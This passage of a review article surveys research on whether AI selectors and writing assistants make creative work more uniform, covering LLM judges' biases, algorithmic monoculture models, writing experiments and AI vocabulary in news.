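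Other biases distorted the verdicts more. When asked which story was more creative, the models increasingly favoured longer stories as training went on, and in OLMo-2 the effect of display order more than doubled. As a basic check, the researchers paired each story with a copy whose words were in random order. Asked which was more creative, both base models nearly always chose the real story, but after training OLMo-2 mostly answered "A", and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time. Every version passed when asked which was "better". Nik Khah and Bahreini suspect that this version of Zephyr treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

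They acknowledge that the models are tiny by current standards and that some of the stories stop mid-sentence. They also note that the two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, so a judge that seemed to like surprising prose might really have liked prose from a particular stage.

The two researchers tried to fix this by using a single model to write less predictable stories. Asking for an improbable story had no effect. Making the model's word choices more random worked, but some of the resulting stories contradicted themselves. When the researchers read eight pairs of stories blind, they preferred the more predictable one six times. A judge that marks down unpredictable writing may therefore sometimes be right.

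These results are compatible with the Italian study. Tutone and colleagues measured the preferences of one fully trained judge, while Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much training changes a preference. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories before anyone trained it to please people. A judge ten times larger could have started with a stronger preference or acquired one during training. No study has yet tracked a large model's judging through its training in the same way.

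### One machine taste or several

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested six models from different companies and found that each had a different set of standards for judging creativity. They asked each model many times how much each of 26 standards matters. Earlier research had found that all 26 matter to people. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast treated 20 of them as important, DeepSeek V3 and ERNIE 3.5 treated 14 as important, Claude Haiku 4.5 12, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 11. The models' answers differed enough that a statistical method sorted them into six groups, one for each model.

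Even so, all the models ranked novelty first, and most gave little weight to context, such as a famous brand or current fashion. When Lyu and colleagues added a sentence of such context to descriptions of 15 Kickstarter products, people rated the products as more creative, but the models' ratings hardly changed. This would be an advantage for a magazine if it reduced the influence of a well-known author's name, but the study tested product ideas, not fiction.

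A model can rank novelty first when asked about its standards and still favour typical work, because it can give familiar work high marks for novelty, as Llama did with the AI stories.

The six models' ratings of 1,103 ideas written by people correlated at 0.41 to 0.52 with those of three trained human raters. The models with the broadest standards agreed most closely with the raters. Agreement was higher than in most of the marketing results, probably because ideas from 293 people vary much more in quality than the average output of 16 similar models.

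Image scorers also differ. HPSv3 and PickScore gave opposite results on the deliberately unconventional pictures, and ImageReward gave less weight to attractive faces than the other scorers did. An editor who switches selectors may therefore get a different shortlist, but not necessarily. Two models that weight usefulness or brand differently could still put the same ten stories at the top if both rank mainly by novelty and rate the same stories as novel.

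## What happens when many editors use the same selector

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that give very similar results. When many editors use the same selector, their choices can become more alike even if the selector isn't biased towards conventional work. The size of the effect depends on how often editors follow the selector.

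Suppose five editors each choose one story to reprint in an anthology, from the same ten equally good stories. Several anthologies can carry the same reprint. If the editors choose at random, each has a 0.9 chance of passing over any given story, so all five pass over it with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The average number of different stories across the five anthologies is

$$10\,(1 - 0.9^5) = 4.1$$

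Now suppose a shared selector recommends one story. Each editor follows the recommendation half the time and otherwise chooses at random from all ten. An editor then picks the recommended story with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, and each of the other nine with probability 0.05. The average becomes

$$(1 - 0.45^5) + 9\,(1 - 0.95^5) = 0.98 + 2.04 = 3.0$$

If all five editors always follow the recommendation, the number of different stories they choose falls to 1. If they each follow it half the time, the number falls by only about a third as much. Quality stays the same in every case because the ten stories are equally good.

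The example leaves out differences in quality, competition for readers, and the fact that real editors don't choose at random. Suppose that, without a selector, each editor would pick one favourite story 40% of the time and each of the other nine equally often. The anthologies would then contain only 3.5 different stories on average. If the editors follow a selector half the time, the average falls to 2.4 if it recommends the favourite, but only to 2.9 if it recommends another story.

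The baseline matters just as much when researchers measure agreement between AI models. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models agreed much more than chance would predict when the researchers accounted only for each model's accuracy, but much of that excess agreement disappeared when they also accounted for some questions being harder than others.

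However, that correction can hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues looked at OpenAI's models alone, the mistakes those models shared made the questions look hard. The excess agreement appeared as they added other companies' models. Similarly, if every editor in publishing had used one selector for years, the stories it overlooked could look weak unless somebody outside the system had also judged them.

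### Two publishers and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a selector can also lower the quality of what is chosen, even when the selector is more accurate than its users' own judgement. Their model has two firms that each hire one candidate, but it applies equally to two publishers that each buy one manuscript. Each manuscript has a true value that is the same for both publishers, but neither can see it. Each publisher can use its own reader's ranking or software that gives everyone the same ranking. The publishers buy in random order, and each buys the highest manuscript on its list that is still available.

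Suppose there are three manuscripts, worth 10, 5 and 0. In one of the standard ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order. Let each such pair multiply the probability by 0.5 for a publisher's own reader and by 0.46 for the software. The reader then puts the best manuscript first 57% of the time, and the software 60%. Working through all the possible rankings gives the average value that each publisher obtains:

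| | Publisher with its own reader | Publisher with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own readers | 6.21 | – |
| One uses each | 6.14 | 6.38 |
| Both use the software | – | 6.18 |

If two publishers both use their own readers, each gets 6.21. If one switches to the software, it gets 6.38 and its rival drops to 6.14. The rival can get 6.18 by switching too. Neither then gains by switching back alone, although both were better off with their own readers.

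The loss comes from the publisher that buys second. If both publishers use the software, the second has to take the runner-up on a list that may be badly wrong. Both miss the best manuscript when the list puts it last, which happens 12.7% of the time. If they use separate readers, the second reader can correct the first one's mistake, so both publishers miss the best manuscript only 11.6% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention potential hit songs as one example of what can be missed this way.

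Their proof requires two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about which work is best, the top work in either must be worth more on average than the next one on the same list. A fresh opinion is then more useful than the runner-up on the old list.
- A firm that chooses second must do better on average when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because a less accurate rival leaves better works behind.

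If both hold, then however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them worse off in total. This happens only when the shared ranking is just slightly better than the private ones. If the software's multiplier were 0.4 instead of 0.46, each publisher would get 6.35 by sharing it, more than they got from their own readers.

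The conditions don't always hold. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With some kinds of error and 15 candidates, a firm does better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked cases are also small. The loss is about 4% in a case with three candidates, and in a case with three firms, each firm's average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They also construct cases in which a positive total turns negative, but these require candidates who would leave a firm worse off if hired.

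### Lost variety, exclusion and shared mistakes

Monoculture can cause three harms, which critics often treat as one. The public sees fewer different works, every editor rejects the same creators, and good works disappear because no second opinion catches a mistake. Each can happen without the others. If the software recommended a randomly chosen writer each year, all five anthologies would carry the same story, but no writer would be shut out for long. If all ten stories are equally good, choosing the same one isn't a mistake, even though readers get less variety.

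Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom everyone rejects}}{\text{product of the separate rejection rates}}$$

In the anthology example, each editor rejects 90% of the stories. If the editors choose at random, 59% of the stories get no place, as expected from the separate rejection rates, so $H$ is 1. If they all follow the selector, 90% get no place and $H$ rises to 1.52.

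Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether algorithms need to be identical to cause this. On census and credit data, models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, although their overall accuracy was nearly the same. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch overlapped more in their failures than models built on the image encoder CLIP.

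These were small models by current standards, and none of them judged creative work. The measure also treats independent decisions as the baseline, so it has the weakness that Jo and colleagues identify. A story that every editor rejects because it is dull raises $H$ as much as one that every editor rejects because their shared selector treats it unfairly.

Shared mistakes are easier to define, at least when there is a right answer. Suppose each of five editors has a 30% chance of missing an excellent story. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it 0.24% of the time. If they all rely on one selector with the same error rate, all five miss it 30% of the time. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) describe this as a case where several tries are little better than one.

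Cohen and colleagues ask whether several models trained on one dataset can avoid failing together. Some errors come from random steps in training, and retraining with fresh randomness can correct them. Others come from the data. If the dataset contains no examples of a rare kind of case, every model trained on it may make the same mistake, and training more models won't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data needed grows with $\log(1/\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the acceptable chance that all the models fail.

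Similarly, an editor who asks the same LLM judge about a story five times may average out some random variation, but can't get knowledge of a literary form that was missing from the judge's training. A second opinion can fill that gap only if it comes from a person or model with a different background.

### What the critics dispute

Raghavan later criticised the argument himself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that a shared algorithm excludes more people from jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however the firms rank them. Once the favourite has taken a job, the next firm hires the runner-up, so a rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. Separate algorithms can also exclude people. If each firm hires only one person and has a different favourite, someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job.

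Some applicants even benefit when firms use the same algorithm. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) finds that sharing one leads firms to hire less suitable people but raises applicants' overall welfare. If one firm wants an applicant, they all do, so that applicant can choose where to work. Similarly, a novelist whose manuscript topped a shared ranking could choose between publishers.

This reply works because the number of jobs is fixed and nobody can hold several at once. The anthologies don't work like that, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge the difference using the example of film awards. Every awards body can honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people there. They expect competition to soften the effect, since few viewers would watch a second ceremony with the same winners.

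They also point out that one algorithm can combine many opinions. In their simulations, firms hired from a pool of 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of each person's quality. Firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people. Firms with separate estimates came close behind, and firms that shared a single ordinary estimate did worst. Averaging is a good answer to the worry about mistakes, if somebody is willing to pay for the separate opinions. It doesn't restore variety, because five editors who follow the combined ranking still reprint the same story.

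*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) calculates how large the loss of quality can get. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper with Raghavan.) The paper allows any number of firms and any mix of shared and private rankings. It proves that the best possible total is at most twice the total in any stable outcome, where no firm could gain if it alone changed its ranking.

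The proof compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those hired in the stable one. There are two possibilities:

- In the stable outcome, rivals have already hired people who account for at least half the value of the best arrangement. The stable total is then at least half the best total.
- More than half of that value is still available when the firms' turns come. Firms could collect at least that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. None of them gains by switching, so together they must already be doing at least as well.

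Kleinberg and colleagues find this reassuring. A limit of two still permits the loss of half the total value, though Hedden and Raghavan note that the loss can be much smaller outside contrived cases. The limit also depends on the rankings being reasonably fair. A ranking must be at least as likely to put a better candidate above a worse one as below, wherever the other candidates are placed. A selector that gives every conventional story a bonus breaks this rule, because it will tend to rank an unusual story below a conventional one that is slightly worse.

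If the right order is only guaranteed to be $1 - \delta$ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

$$1 + \frac{1}{(1-\delta)^2}$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the best total could be up to five times the stable one. If the rankings can be wrong in any way, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. The reassurance is therefore weakest for the kind of selector that critics of homogenisation worry about. It also concerns only the total value of what firms choose, which in the anthology example stays the same while the number of different stories falls from 4.1 to 1.

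### From hiring to books, films and music

Buying a manuscript or screenplay resembles hiring, because the buyer normally takes it off the market. Rivals then have to choose something else, so a shared ranking need not reduce the number of works that find a buyer. Once a book, film or song is out, however, any number of reviewers, prize juries, festival programmers and playlist editors can choose it. Monoculture is therefore more likely to reduce variety at this later stage.

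In hiring models, each candidate also has the same value to every firm, which leaves out individual taste. If two editors with different tastes follow one ranking, at least one may get a story that suits the magazine less well, even if the ranking is accurate about craft.

Hedden and Raghavan's most serious objection to monoculture applies particularly well to music. Suppose playlist editors are choosing between two unknown bands, and each editor picks the one with the better record so far. If the better band has an unlucky start, editors stop choosing it and learn nothing more about it. One unlucky start can be enough to end the band's chances when all editors see the same record, but if separate groups of editors keep separate records, another group may still discover it.

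If any number of people can choose the same option, then over a long enough period, people with shared information provably fail to identify the better option more often than people in separate groups. This assumption holds for playlists but not for jobs. In practice, many platforms deliberately show people some uncertain options, and people who have different tastes or ignore recommendations also help to discover neglected work. Real selectors disagree to some extent, which makes complete monoculture less likely.

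Competition can also push editors apart. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, models rivals who use the same generator, but the arithmetic works for choosing as well as writing. Suppose one kind of novel has a demand of 3 and another a demand of 2, and two publishers who bring out the same kind split its demand equally. Without competition, both would always publish the popular kind. With it, each settles on publishing that kind with probability $p$, at which both kinds pay equally well on average:

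$$3\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right) = 2\left(1 - \frac{1-p}{2}\right)$$

This gives $p = 4/5$, so both kinds of novel appear 32% of the time. The publishers would together meet the most demand if each chose the popular kind only 3/5 of the time, and both kinds would then appear 48% of the time. Competition therefore restores some variety, but less than would be best for readers and publishers together.

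An incentive to choose differently may restore less variety if editors let software decide. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets, cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which players earned more by making different choices from one another. People's choices became more varied, while language models' choices stayed about as similar as before.

Human gatekeepers copied one another long before they had AI selectors. When publishers consider a manuscript, they often look for "comp titles", comparable books already in print. According to the publisher Ooligan Press, recent sales of these books help show whether a new one is likely to make enough money. The Bookseller's *Calling time on comps* calls publishing a "hopelessly standardized process" in which comp titles are one of the boxes to tick. The Millions' *How White Are Your Comp Titles?* (2019)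 reports an analysis by the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, which found that comp titles were even whiter than the publishing industry, itself about 86% white. The *Review* argued that this made it exceptionally difficult for writers of colour to place books with the largest publishers.

Editors who compare manuscripts with the same past successes can thus exclude some of the same books, as they might if they shared an algorithm. A selector trained on those successes might add little to this effect, or might entrench it by comparing every manuscript with them. A selector that recommended books the editors would not otherwise have chosen could increase variety if they followed it only some of the time.

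Copying between people can also make success more unequal and harder to predict. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), 14,341 people downloaded songs they didn't know, either with or without information about what earlier participants had chosen. Both effects were larger when participants could influence one another more strongly. The best songs rarely did badly, but quality only partly determined the results. In a follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), distorted information about popularity weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and reduced the total number of downloads.

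Imitation therefore leaves much to luck, and a different song might win if the same market started again. A selector with a fixed ranking would pick the same winner every time. That could help a good song that would otherwise have had an unlucky start, but a song the selector underrates would lose in every market that used the selector. A selector trained on sales or download counts could have both problems, because it would rank the lucky winners of earlier copying as the best work and recommend more like them to everyone.

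## Experiments on writing with AI

A shared AI tool makes writers' work more alike only if they use what it offers. Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early test of this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. About 88% of those with access to GPT-4 asked for at least one idea.

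Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI. They scored each story for novelty and for "usefulness", which covered whether it suited its readers, could become a book and might attract a publisher. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for stories by writers offered AI than for stories written without it.

| Gain in rating | One idea | Up to five ideas |
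|---|---|---|
| Novelty, all writers | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Usefulness, all writers | 3.7% | 9.0% |
| Novelty, less creative writers | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| Usefulness, less creative writers | 5.5% | 11.5% |

Doshi and Hauser measured the writers' creativity beforehand with the Divergent Association Task, the word-listing test that Wenger and Kenett also used. The highest scorers gained very little from AI, because their stories already rated well. The lowest scorers caught up with them when up to five AI ideas were available. Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier. Writers with AI rated their own stories about the same as writers without it did.

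The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average embedding of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and by 0.72 with up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among the unaided stories. The effect is small but fairly solid, since Liu and Shu found it again with three other encoders. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using AI while readers get a narrower set of stories.

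### Anchoring and narrow suggestions

Doshi and Hauser propose anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point, as the explanation. A writer who has just read an idea about a lost map will probably write about the map, whereas one with a blank page might consider a ghost, a divorce and a football match before choosing one.

To check this, they measured how close each story was to the first idea its writer had received. For writers who hadn't received one, they used a random idea on the same topic. Stories by writers with access to AI were about 5% closer. These writers clearly used the ideas they received, but the comparison can't show how many other ideas they would have considered on their own.

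Anchoring on AI suggestions makes stories more similar only if the suggestions are similar. If five writers each received a very different idea and stayed close to it, their stories would still differ.

An earlier experiment helps separate the two causes. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 freelancers with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session, a freelancer wrote three short argumentative essays: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. The freelancers wrote 300 essays on ten topics. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, and each model supplied roughly a third of the text of the essays written with it.

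Padmakumar and He found that only InstructGPT made the essays detectably more alike. They reduced each essay to its key points and measured how much the wording of those points overlapped with that of other essays on the same topic. The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The freelancers relied on both models about equally, so the difference seems to come from the narrower range of InstructGPT's suggestions. The sentences they typed themselves were as varied as before, so the added similarity came from the text they accepted.

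Both models are long obsolete, but this is still a useful comparison because today's chatbots also go through preference training.

In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared ChatGPT with another creativity aid to test whether any outside prompt would narrow people's ideas in the same way. Among their 36 participants, different people's ideas were less distinct from one another with ChatGPT than with the other aid.

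### What the experiments add up to

The most recent summary comes from de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, who combined 61 results from 19 studies. The studies compared people who used generative AI with people who worked alone, as Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as $d = 0.334$, where

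$$d = \frac{\text{average similarity with AI} - \text{average similarity without AI}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

This means that the average similarity score rose by a third of the usual spread between works, not that works became 33% more alike. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and someone picks one AI-assisted work and one unaided work at random. The AI-assisted work will be closer to the rest of its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The two curves overlap by about 87%, so an editor couldn't reliably tell from one story's resemblance to others whether its author had used AI.

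De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that such a subtle effect could still matter when very many people use similar systems. Simple arithmetic gives their argument some support. Suppose two stories become more alike only if both writers used AI. If 10% of a magazine's contributors use it, only 1% of pairs of stories are affected. At 50% the share is 25%, and at 90% it is 81%. An editor might therefore see almost no change for some time, then a fairly quick one as more contributors use AI.

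The effect was largest when people generated ideas for a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was smaller in very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, and the analysis found no strong evidence of differences between very open tasks, writing and visual art. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so people may be more willing to take the one they are offered. Much editorial work, such as finding a headline for a finished article or a theme for an anniversary issue, is closer to a defined problem than to a very open task.

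The biggest gap in the evidence concerns professionals and long projects. Doshi and Hauser didn't choose their writers from the creative industries. Padmakumar and He's freelancers had relevant experience but spent about 15 minutes on each essay. Nobody in these experiments revised a manuscript for a year or had a reputation to protect. A novelist who consults a chatbot every day might absorb far more from it than someone who reads a single idea, or might discard nearly all of its suggestions in later drafts. Average results from short tasks can't show which is more likely. There are also few studies of music, of work outside the laboratory, or of what happens after people stop using AI.

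### Who supplies the idea

In most of these experiments, AI contributed some of the ideas, but many writers use it only to improve the wording of their own. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested whether this use has the same effect. They recruited 644 people, about half of them native English speakers and the rest speakers of 34 other first languages. Each person wrote four metaphors in English, for a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film or television show, and a messy room, using the form "It feels like..., This is because...".

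One group worked without AI. In the second group, GPT-4o offered five metaphors with explanations before people wrote anything. In the third, people thought of their own metaphor, and then GPT-4o offered five ways of explaining it. To guard against cheating, the survey ended 65 sessions in which people kept switching to other windows.

Dong and Yakura then left out the explanations and measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic in the same group.

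| Average similarity | No AI | AI offers metaphors | AI offers explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike when AI offered them, but not when people had to think of their own first. Squaring these figures roughly converts them into average pairwise similarity, $H$, because the average of many embeddings of length one has a length of about $\sqrt{H}$, which is also the average similarity of the works to it. For both groups of speakers together, this gives an $H$ of about 0.17 without AI and 0.21 with AI metaphors, an increase of roughly a fifth.

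Without AI, the non-native speakers were more varied than the native speakers. With AI metaphors, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and Dong and Yakura conclude that AI reduced the non-native speakers' advantage. That is plausible, but their direct test of whether the gap had changed was inconclusive. The evidence that AI metaphors reduced variety overall is much stronger.

As in the story experiment, using AI improved ratings. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing how they had been written. AI metaphors raised scores for fit and explanation by three to four points in both groups, and scores for novelty and surprise by nearly five points among native speakers. Among non-native speakers, novelty scores improved only for the weakest metaphors, which fits Dong and Yakura's claim that AI raised the floor but not the ceiling. Among native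 speakers, however, the gain was 7.5 points near the bottom and still 4.5 points near the top.

The researchers also had three AI models simulate every participant from details such as age, education and first language. All the simulated groups were less varied than any of the human groups, including the people given AI metaphors. The most varied simulated group, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about 75% of the diversity of people working without AI.

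The experiment tested one-line metaphors and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over to novels or to current models. It does show that two writers can use the same AI tool with very different effects on variety. Using AI only to polish may still make writing more uniform. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, the work of the group that had received only explanations was also more alike than that of people without AI. The group's ideas had stayed varied, but the way it expressed them had converged.

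### Random seeds and solutions

Researchers can look for the same split outside the laboratory in computer code, because what a program does is easier to separate from how it is written. In each contest on the website Kaggle, people compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs from 285 of these contests between 2019 and mid-2026.

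Burtch begins with the "seed", a number that programmers set so that a machine-learning program gets the same random numbers each time it runs. Almost any seed will do, but many programmers had long used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used 42, and the share had been growing by about 0.3 percentage points a month. It then grew by about 1.2 points a month, according to the coefficients of Burtch's regression. The share reached 91.9% in May 2026.

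For the rest of the code, Burtch used two measures. One counts the words and symbols in a program, so it responds to details such as variable names. The other is an embedding from an encoder that places programs close together when they do similar jobs. Burtch checked both measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, and each measure grouped the programs as intended. After ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest became more alike in their wording, but Burtch found no clear change in how similar their approaches were. Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge.

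Burtch's explanation for this is that choices converge only when people leave them to an AI assistant. For example, a contestant might tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not which seed, so the assistant fills in its usual value.

This explanation is sensible, but the evidence that approaches stayed varied is weaker than the evidence that wording converged. Relative to the earlier trend, the average distance between programs changed by −0.0017 a month for wording and by −0.0007 for approach. The second figure could be due to chance, but its margin of error runs from −0.0021 to +0.0006, so approaches might have been converging just as fast. Contests with more AI-written comments also had programs that were more similar in both wording and approach, although the link was about half as strong for approach.

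Burtch's distance measure also raises a technical worry, because it subtracts the average embedding and rescales the results first. That correction reversed the homogenising effect when Liu and Shu applied it to Doshi and Hauser's stories. However, another of Burtch's measures avoids the rescaling. It counts the independent ways in which the programs in a contest differ, and it fell for wording but not for approach.

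Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to differ, since they are trying to beat one another. A programmer who just wants a bug fixed may not care how the assistant does it, so programmers' approaches could converge too.

### AI's favourite words in the news

Studies of ordinary prose cover far more writing but measure much less about it. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) first identified words that AI overuses. He took up to 100,000 sentences per language from news published in 2020 and 2021, gave the first half of each to GPT-4.1-mini and compared the model's ending with the real one. In English, some form of "emphasize" appeared in the opening words of 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones, and "additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's and none of the human ones.

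The model overused words with similar meanings in unrelated languages. It overused verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" in 24 of the 34 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18.

Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model most overused in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. Their frequency changed by an average of +15.1%, compared with −4.5% for a set of words that the model and people used about equally often. It rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 29.9% in Japanese. In ten languages with records back to 2012, the frequency of selected overused words had changed little before 2022 and then rose much faster.

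These are correlations, and the mix of news sites in the collection changed over the years, which Juzek couldn't control for. The falls in some languages suggest that this change affected the results. Models also differ in which words they overuse. The rankings for GPT and Google's Gemini correlated at only 0.46, so a newsroom that used both might not converge on one vocabulary.

The trend in English has continued beyond the end of Juzek's data. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* covers 490,000 English web pages and counts words such as "crucial", "delve" and "tapestry". These words appeared 11.9 times per 10,000 words in early 2023 and 26.0 times in early 2026. Most of the increase had happened by early 2024.

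Neither count can distinguish writing by people who have picked up AI's vocabulary from text that AI generated, and AI-generated text is common. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2026) found that opinion pieces in three leading newspapers were 6.4 times more likely to contain AI-generated text than those papers' news articles. In a separate check of 100 articles that a detector had flagged, only five disclosed any use of AI.

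Articles can share more vocabulary without becoming more alike overall. For example, two reporters can both use the word "crucial", one in a story about a flood and the other in a story about an election. Juzek accepts this, and cites an earlier study of English news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear sign of homogenisation.

### Style and substance

Some researchers believe that AI is standardising how people think as well as how they write. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports on an opinion paper that makes this argument, by computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California. Burtch urges caution about such claims because most studies of prose don't separate wording from ideas. If style converges and substance doesn't, readers will often see words like "crucial" and "emphasize" but will still get different stories.

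The largest study to measure variety of words and variety of ideas separately suggests the opposite. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas. For example, one applicant might use a rich vocabulary to write about captaining a team and another to write about working in a shop, but both might conclude that setbacks had made them resilient.

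The US Supreme Court also ended race-conscious admissions during this period, in June 2023, which may have affected what applicants chose to write about. This matters particularly because the trends were strongest among minority applicants. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments in which using AI produced the same split between words and ideas, so AI is probably at least part of the cause.

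Burtch's point about delegation can reconcile much of this. Kaggle contestants usually have a view about which algorithm to use, whereas a 17-year-old may not know what a summer job taught them and may ask a chatbot. Dong and Yakura's experiment also fits, since metaphors converged when AI offered metaphors and explanations converged when it offered explanations. On this account, neither style nor substance is inherently safer to delegate to AI. A magazine editor who uses AI to smooth every contributor's prose risks making the contributors sound alike, and one who uses it to suggest plots risks getting the same plots as other magazines.

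It doesn't explain why the applicants' words became more varied, since they presumably left some of the wording to AI too. Part of the answer may be that one essay can have a wide vocabulary without differing much from the next. Two essays could each use 300 different words but share all of them. In Padmakumar and He's experiment, InstructGPT barely changed the variety of single words, but repeats among five-word phrases rose from 0.9% to 2.3%. The essays' key points also became less varied.

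A wide vocabulary can also mislead readers. Moon and colleagues' raters judged the later essays more creative because their words were more varied. The raters did so even when they considered many essays together, which is when an editor would be most likely to notice that the ideas were the same.

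## Whether human choice can restore variety

People have very different amounts of control over AI-assisted work depending on whether they rewrite a draft, comment on it or just pick it from a list. This matters because a common reply to worries about AI and sameness is that a person still makes the final choice.

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared several such roles by passing stories along a chain of six steps: plan, write, review, revise, review again and revise again. At each step, a new contributor received the writing prompt and the work so far. Some chains used only people and others only AI agents running GPT-4 Turbo. In the rest, people filled one role and AI did everything else. The chains involved 333 people and produced 427 story versions.

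The researchers measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt under the same arrangement. The figures for mixed chains are based on the final versions.

| Steps done by people | Diversity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.53 |
| Both revisions | 0.40 |
| The plan | 0.36 |
| The first draft | 0.28 |
| Both reviews | 0.21 |
| None | 0.19 |

A human plan closed roughly half of the gap in variety between the all-human chains and the all-AI ones. Human reviewing, which is closest to an editor sending notes, made no detectable difference. The AI revisers could ignore the notes, and Li and colleagues report that they mostly did. Reviewers also enjoyed the work less than people who wrote drafts.

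Human influence survived later AI steps better when people wrote the plan than when they wrote the draft. Stories from human plans and stories that people had drafted started out about equally varied. Two rounds of AI review and revision then reduced diversity by about 0.04 for the planned stories and 0.08 for the human drafts. This may be because a plan settles what happens in the story, which AI revisers mostly left alone. In the all-AI chains, paraphrasing made up 44% of the changes and contributions that Li and colleagues counted, while people more often dropped or transformed parts of the story. A language model did the counting, so the exact shares are uncertain. People who drafted from an AI plan had less of the plot to invent, so more of their variety may have been in wording that AI then smoothed out.

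Of the mixed chains, those with human revisers produced the most diverse stories. But revisers made the final changes and worked on each story twice, whereas planners worked on it once, and the difference in diversity between the two could be due to chance. The revised stories also had the lowest average creativity rating of the mixed chains, 4.54 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for the reviewed stories, though this difference could also be due to chance.

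GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer ones might treat human contributions differently. The experiment also didn't let anyone reject a story and ask for another, so it didn't test choosing from a list.

A person choosing from a list of AI drafts can restore only the variety that the list contains. In the earlier ghost-story example, the base model gave opening C a probability of 20%. An editor who loves C and asks for ten drafts would see it at least once 89% of the time. With the strongest typicality bias in that example, C's probability falls to about 2%, and the editor would see it only 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the editor can choose only A or B, however distinctive their taste.

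### Rewarding originality

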